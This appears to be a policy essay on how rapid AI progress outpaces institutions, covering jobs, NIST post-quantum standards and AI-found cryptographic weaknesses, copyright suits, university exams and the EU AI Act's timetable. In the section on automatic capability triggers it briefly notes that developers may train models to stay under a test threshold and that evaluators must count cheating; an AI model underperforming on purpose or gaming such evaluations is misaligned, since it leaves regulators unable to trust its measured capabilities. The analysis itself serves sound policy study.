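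The software in the Swedish trial was a specialised image reader, not a language model, so progress in language models affects radiologists less directly. Language models can already help them draft reports and summarise a patient's history. The next step in screening would be to let software clear low-risk images without a radiologist, and that needs its own trial. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in 2021, and its full results came out in 2026. A similar trial that began in December 2026 would not have full results by June 2028, however good the models had become. Hospitals could move faster on weaker evidence, but they would be liable for the cancers they missed.

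### Would agents that can do whole jobs break the pattern?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that employment will hold up even if models improve a lot. *Lab vs. Life* recounts that their original essay put AI's transformative effects decades away. Their newer argument, about software, is that people will still make the hard decisions at the start of a job and answer for the result at the end. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can get the same decision from AI, so people move on to harder ones. Teams must also answer for what they deliver, and society can enforce that through law and shared norms. They expect engineers to become like crane operators, who supervise a machine that does the heavy lifting. Cheaper software would then mean more software and probably more engineers.

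*AI is not normal technology* and other critiques of this view argue that it is a mistake to expect AI to follow the course of earlier technologies. People have stayed valuable because tools such as chatbots and spreadsheets do some tasks and leave the rest to them. An agent that could also decide, test and deliver would leave no tasks for people. It might also be easier to adopt than earlier tools, because an employer could give it the accounts and instructions that a new remote colleague would get, and the agent could do much of the work of adapting to the workplace. Liability might be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a supplier or an insurer could agree to cover an agent's mistakes once the agent had a good enough record.

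Measured results so far favour Narayanan and Kapoor. In the payroll data, employment grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. According to Fairlie and Wu, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now. Dario Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs remains a projection.

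But these results come from a period when no agent could do a whole job, so they can't show what would happen if one could. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that model weakness isn't the reason planning and delivery resist automation. That claim seems too strong. Teams review agents' code partly because it is so often wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that today's AI is too unreliable to ship without supervision. If mistakes became rare, teams would drop some of that review, at least where no law requires it. Their case is much stronger for medicine and legal practice, where the law does require review.

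Established employers may also matter less than new ones. A large firm's contracts, managers and habits suit its present staff and can take years to change. A firm founded in 2027 could start with agents and a few experienced people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. Their own data would miss many such firms because ADP's clients tend to be larger.

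Suppose, based on the last row of the table, that new firms needed only 14.5% of the usual hours for each piece of work and total demand stayed flat. If they won a tenth of a profession's customers, its total hours would fall by about 9%, and if they won half, by about 43%, even if established firms didn't change how they worked. How fast new firms could win customers would depend on price and trust. Consumers can adopt agents quickly when little is at stake. thezvi reports that purchases through shopping agents grew 80-fold in three months in late 2026, from a tiny base. But a company choosing an auditor or a defense lawyer will probably wait for a longer track record.

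## What rapid progress would mean for standards bodies, courts, universities and regulators

It takes time to replace a technical standard, decide a lawsuit, redesign a degree or change the rules that govern a profession. The faster models improve, the more they change before the work is finished.

### Measuring delay in doublings

An institution has to notice a change, work out how to respond, make a decision and get people to follow it. Suppose a regulator takes six months to notice that agents are doing something new, ten to consult on a rule and two to adopt it, and then gives firms six more to comply. The rule applies 24 months after the new behavior began.

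At METR's November estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold in those 24 months. If the regulator started when models could do 64-hour tasks, the rule would first apply to models that could do 6,400-hour tasks, about three years of full-time work for one person. The time horizon would grow about 48-fold at METR's January estimate of 4.3 months per doubling, and 11-fold at the old rate of seven months.

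Because the growth is exponential, halving the delay cuts the change by much more than half. A regulator that finished in 12 months instead of 24 would face tenfold growth instead of 100-fold. But the evidence behind a rule keeps getting older after the rule takes effect. If a rule that took 24 months to finish then stays unchanged for five years, its evidence is on average four and a half years old while the rule is in force.

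The practical change is probably much smaller than 100-fold, because the 3.6-month doubling time comes mostly from work that can be checked. At the pace seen on OpenAI's real research tasks, the 50% horizon would grow about 28-fold in two years. The 80% horizon would only double or triple, though the evidence for that is weaker.

Many rules don't depend on how long a task a model can complete. A rule that a doctor must sign every scan report, for example, works much the same whether or not the software behind the report could also do a week's programming. The rules most at risk are those that depend on machines being unable to do something, such as write a passing essay or find a flaw in a code that experts have studied for years.

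### Standards bodies and the search for safer codes

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could solve the problems behind RSA and the other public-key systems in common use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore runs open competitions for replacements, known as post-quantum algorithms. The first took eight years and produced standards in 2024.

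HAWK was a candidate in a later competition for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and was one of nine schemes entering a third, which NIST expected to last about two more years (Smith, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*, May 2026).

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but nobody had found a way to uncover it. Two Claude agents worked on the idea, and one gave it up as infeasible while the other made it work.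 The person in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly helped with project management.

The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-256, a deliberately weak test version, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Хакер's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, reports that the break took three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The full-strength versions were still impractical to break, but they needed keys twice as large to be as secure as the designers had intended. HAWK's main attraction was its small size. Its signatures take 555 bytes, and Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* gives 666 for FN-DSA, a rival scheme much closer to becoming a standard. Doubling the size of HAWK's signatures would have removed that advantage.

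Anthropic published the attack on HAWK on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They acted so soon after publication partly because Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. They also had code that ran it from start to finish, which left little to dispute. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and the designers needed no one's permission to withdraw it. NIST's competitions exist to find such flaws. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, said that every round so far had eliminated at least one algorithm (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration as Google phases out*).

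The November results were more worrying because they concerned standards already in use. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an internal Claude model had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for agreeing on secret keys and for signatures. Its running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier attacks, so it is faster on large enough problems. At the sizes used in practice, it is far slower.

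Suppose, for example, that the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At a size of 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. At 16,384, the old one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ and the new one takes only 2²⁷⁴⁴. A bank with a key of size 1,024 would have no reason to worry about the new attack yet, even though a mathematician would call it a breakthrough.

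Twenty-one cryptographers, calling themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, reached a similar verdict on the real attack the day it was published. They found that it fell far short of breaking either standard, but they expected it to improve and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum encryption. They responded so quickly largely because they had prepared. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic had privately shown the findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* confirms that the panel had advance notice.

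Machine-checked proofs helped too. When a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattices in 2024, reviewers had to search the argument for mistakes and soon found a fatal one (Schneier 2024, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*). In 2026 AI models wrote the proofs in Lean, so the panel could concentrate on what the theorem meant for real keys. A proof checker can't settle that question, because a formally verified proof doesn't establish the security consequences that people attach to it (Knodel 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*).

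NIST responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, and it promised to retire the old ones faster but gave no new dates. It had finalized its existing schedule only 37 days earlier, on 27 October. Under that schedule, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*, NIST discourages RSA and similar systems after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. The same document says past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. Ten years is 33 doublings at the November rate, which is too many for the comparison to be very meaningful.

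The slow part is therefore replacing the old algorithms. Government agencies have to find every device and program that uses them, and federal auditors reported in October that many hadn't done so. A company that controls its own software can act sooner. Google has announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will warn users about sites that rely on certificate authorities with one common type of older key, which gives those sites about three months. Delay also creates a risk that a later fix can't remove, because spies can store encrypted data today and decrypt it once they have the means.

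Other discoveries may prove more serious than the lattice papers. On 2 December US agencies said that AI companies had made other, still unpublished discoveries that affect encryption in use now, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, said it would be a miracle if all of today's cryptography survived AI unscathed. If he is right, NIST will probably learn of the next serious flaw within days of its discovery, then need years to get rid of the affected systems.

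### Courts and models from years ago

A judge can rule only after someone has sued, and only on the facts of that case. In May 2020 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued a start-up called ROSS Intelligence for copying Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing search tool. ROSS closed in January 2021. A federal appeals court ruled against it on 29 September 2026, more than six years after the suit began. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) explains that the court did not consider the copying fair use, the exception that lets people copy some protected work without permission. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling did not settle whether training generative AI on protected work is fair use.

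Two judges in California had ruled on generative AI sooner. In June 2025, one decided a case about books that Anthropic had started collecting in 2021, and the other decided a suit that authors had brought against Meta in 2023, a few months after the company released its first Llama model. Both found that training the models was fair use. In the Meta case, however, Judge Vince Chhabria thought such training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Meta won largely because the authors had produced too little evidence of this.

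On that reasoning, delay can change who wins. The harm to authors depends on how well models write, and evidence about a 2023 model is a poor guide to the competition authors face from a 2026 one. An appeal doesn't easily fix this, since appeals courts generally work from the record of the original trial. The age of the model hardly matters for other questions. Whether a company may train on pirated copies is much the same question for GPT-4 and for GPT-6, and a court may answer it better in a slow case where both sides test the evidence than in a fast one.

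Copyright suits against AI companies produced a large settlement sooner than a precedent. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and about a year later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. The judge had let the authors sue as a group, and copyright law sets damages per work, so both sides could estimate what a defeat would cost. But a settlement binds only the people it covers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and according to Authors Alliance, the combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026.

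### Universities and journals

A student who began a three-year degree in September 2026 will graduate in mid-2029. At the November rate, the time horizon would double about nine times before then, so the course's designers can't have known which tools graduates would use at work.

Universities had trouble detecting AI-written work well before the latest models. Scarfe and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, secretly submitted answers written by GPT-4 to unsupervised online psychology exams at the University of Reading. Markers failed to flag 94% of them and on average gave them higher grades than real students' work. Better models can only have made such answers harder to spot, and detection software isn't a good substitute for markers. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a university that checks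 10,000 of them accuses about 100 innocent students.

Universities can respond quickly by returning to supervised exams, which need no new technology and often no new rules. But these exams can't test what a student can do with a month and a library, which is closer to most graduate jobs. Universities can also talk to each student about their work, but at 20 minutes each, a course with 300 students takes 100 hours of examiners' time.

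Teaching beginners is harder than examining them. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17% worse on the exam, which they took without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, but students can still choose an ordinary chatbot at home.

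Research has the same difficulty at a higher level. Somebody has to know enough to check what a model produces, and people have usually gained that knowledge by doing the work the model now does. In its second July result, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model took about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was right.

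At that ratio, one model working continuously would keep about eight people busy checking its work. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would take about 120 person-years to check, and no journal has that many spare referees. Mathematicians coped because many of the results came with formal proofs that a computer could check, and the HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run it. Historians and sociologists have no comparable way to check results, so ordinary referees in those fields would have to review large numbers of plausible machine-made papers.

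Journals may also have to change what they publish. Chris Peikert, a lattice expert and member of the review group, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). A failed attack by a strong model is some evidence that a code is safe. Journals have rarely wanted papers on what didn't work, but a model's attempts are easy to repeat and leave a complete record.

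### The EU AI Act, from draft to application

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far, and its timetable spans most of the history of modern language models.

| Date | Step | OpenAI's leading public model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on its main terms | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | GPT-4o |
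| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | o3 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can start fining those makers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| December 2027 | Latest start for many "high-risk" duties, as the Commission proposed in 2025 | |

The original draft centred on the high-risk duties, which include record-keeping and human oversight for uses such as software that ranks job applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. On that timetable, employers would first have to follow the duties more than six and a half years after the Commission wrote them.

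The delay happened partly because Europe's standards bodies were slow too. Companies need technical standards that spell out how to comply, and the standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for delivering them. Starting the duties anyway would have meant punishing firms for failing to meet requirements that nobody had yet defined, so the delay is easier to defend than it first looks. The delay also suited companies that had lobbied for one.

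The parts about general-purpose models moved much faster. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for them. After ChatGPT's release, negotiators added some and left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code in under a year, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Legislators had decided who should write the details and by when, and the Commission could revise them later without a new law.

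Even so, one threshold in those rules is quickly becoming outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. If algorithmic efficiency has risen sixfold a year since negotiators chose that figure in December 2023, a developer could match the models they had in mind with about 5 × 10²² operations. If it has risen threefold a year, the developer would need about 4 × 10²³. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model individually, but only after someone notices the need.

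### Proposals for faster institutions

A regulator could write a rule in advance that takes effect when models reach a certain measured capability. In the 24-month example, the consultation and the vote would already be over, so the delay would shrink to 12 months, with six to notice and six to comply. Growth over the delay would fall from 100-fold to tenfold.

The capabilities that would set off an automatic rule are hard to measure. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spanned 13 months of progress at the November rate, slightly more than the 12 months the rule saves. Whether a 40-hour threshold applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how the evaluator counted cheating. Developers who know the threshold may also train models to stay under it on the test, and they will want a say in choosing the test. Automatic triggers therefore seem best suited to light duties, such as reporting or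 extra testing, where a false alarm does little damage. They make more sense for cryptographic codes, because cryptographers already express a code's strength as the number of operations in the best known attack.

Expert panels shorten the deliberation. The November panel gave a useful answer within a day, but it was not a standing body. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, its website had appeared only the day before and did not explain how the panel would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Older arrangements are more settled. For example, CFRG, a research group that advises the internet's standards community on cryptography, has had a review panel since 2016 that publishes advisory reviews.

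Capture is a real concern in a field this small. One member of the November panel, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Other members have ties to cryptocurrency firms. They served in a personal capacity, and it would be hard to find 21 lattice experts with no stake in lattices. Britain's cybersecurity agency also concluded that the attack posed no practical threat, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the verdict. An unbiased panel can still be wrong, and fast agreement among people who have worked together for years is weaker evidence than it seems. Publishing the panel's reasoning helps guard against both bias and error, because outsiders can challenge it.

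Required disclosure would help institutions notice changes sooner. Anthropic told HAWK's designers and the lattice experts voluntarily, and another company might not. But partial disclosure has drawbacks, as the rumours in late November show. Metz recounts in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Elon Musk repeated a claim that a lab had broken RSA, and that Anthropic's share price rose 15%. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long.

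Those two weeks of secrecy also gave the panel time to get the answer right. A law could require publication after a fixed period of private review, with exceptions for flaws that attackers could use immediately. The exceptions would be the weak point, since companies and intelligence agencies would both have reasons to stretch them. A duty to report every significant finding could also produce more reports than the recipients can handle, as has already happened with AI-discovered software bugs.

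Early access lets outside evaluators examine a model sooner. It can work well, but an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften criticism, and the company can control what the public learns, as it did with METR's report. The time gained is also modest. Noticing a capability 12 weeks earlier, roughly Anthropic's internal lead over its public models in November, would cut growth over the 24-month process from 100-fold to about 60-fold. That would help, but the process would still need to be shorter.

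All four proposals leave the last stage, application, about as slow as before. For this stage, NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends building systems so that engineers can swap algorithms without interrupting the service. This costs more at the start, and a system that accepts several algorithms may let an attacker make it use the weakest. But an organisation that can replace a broken algorithm in a week has much less need to predict when it will be broken.
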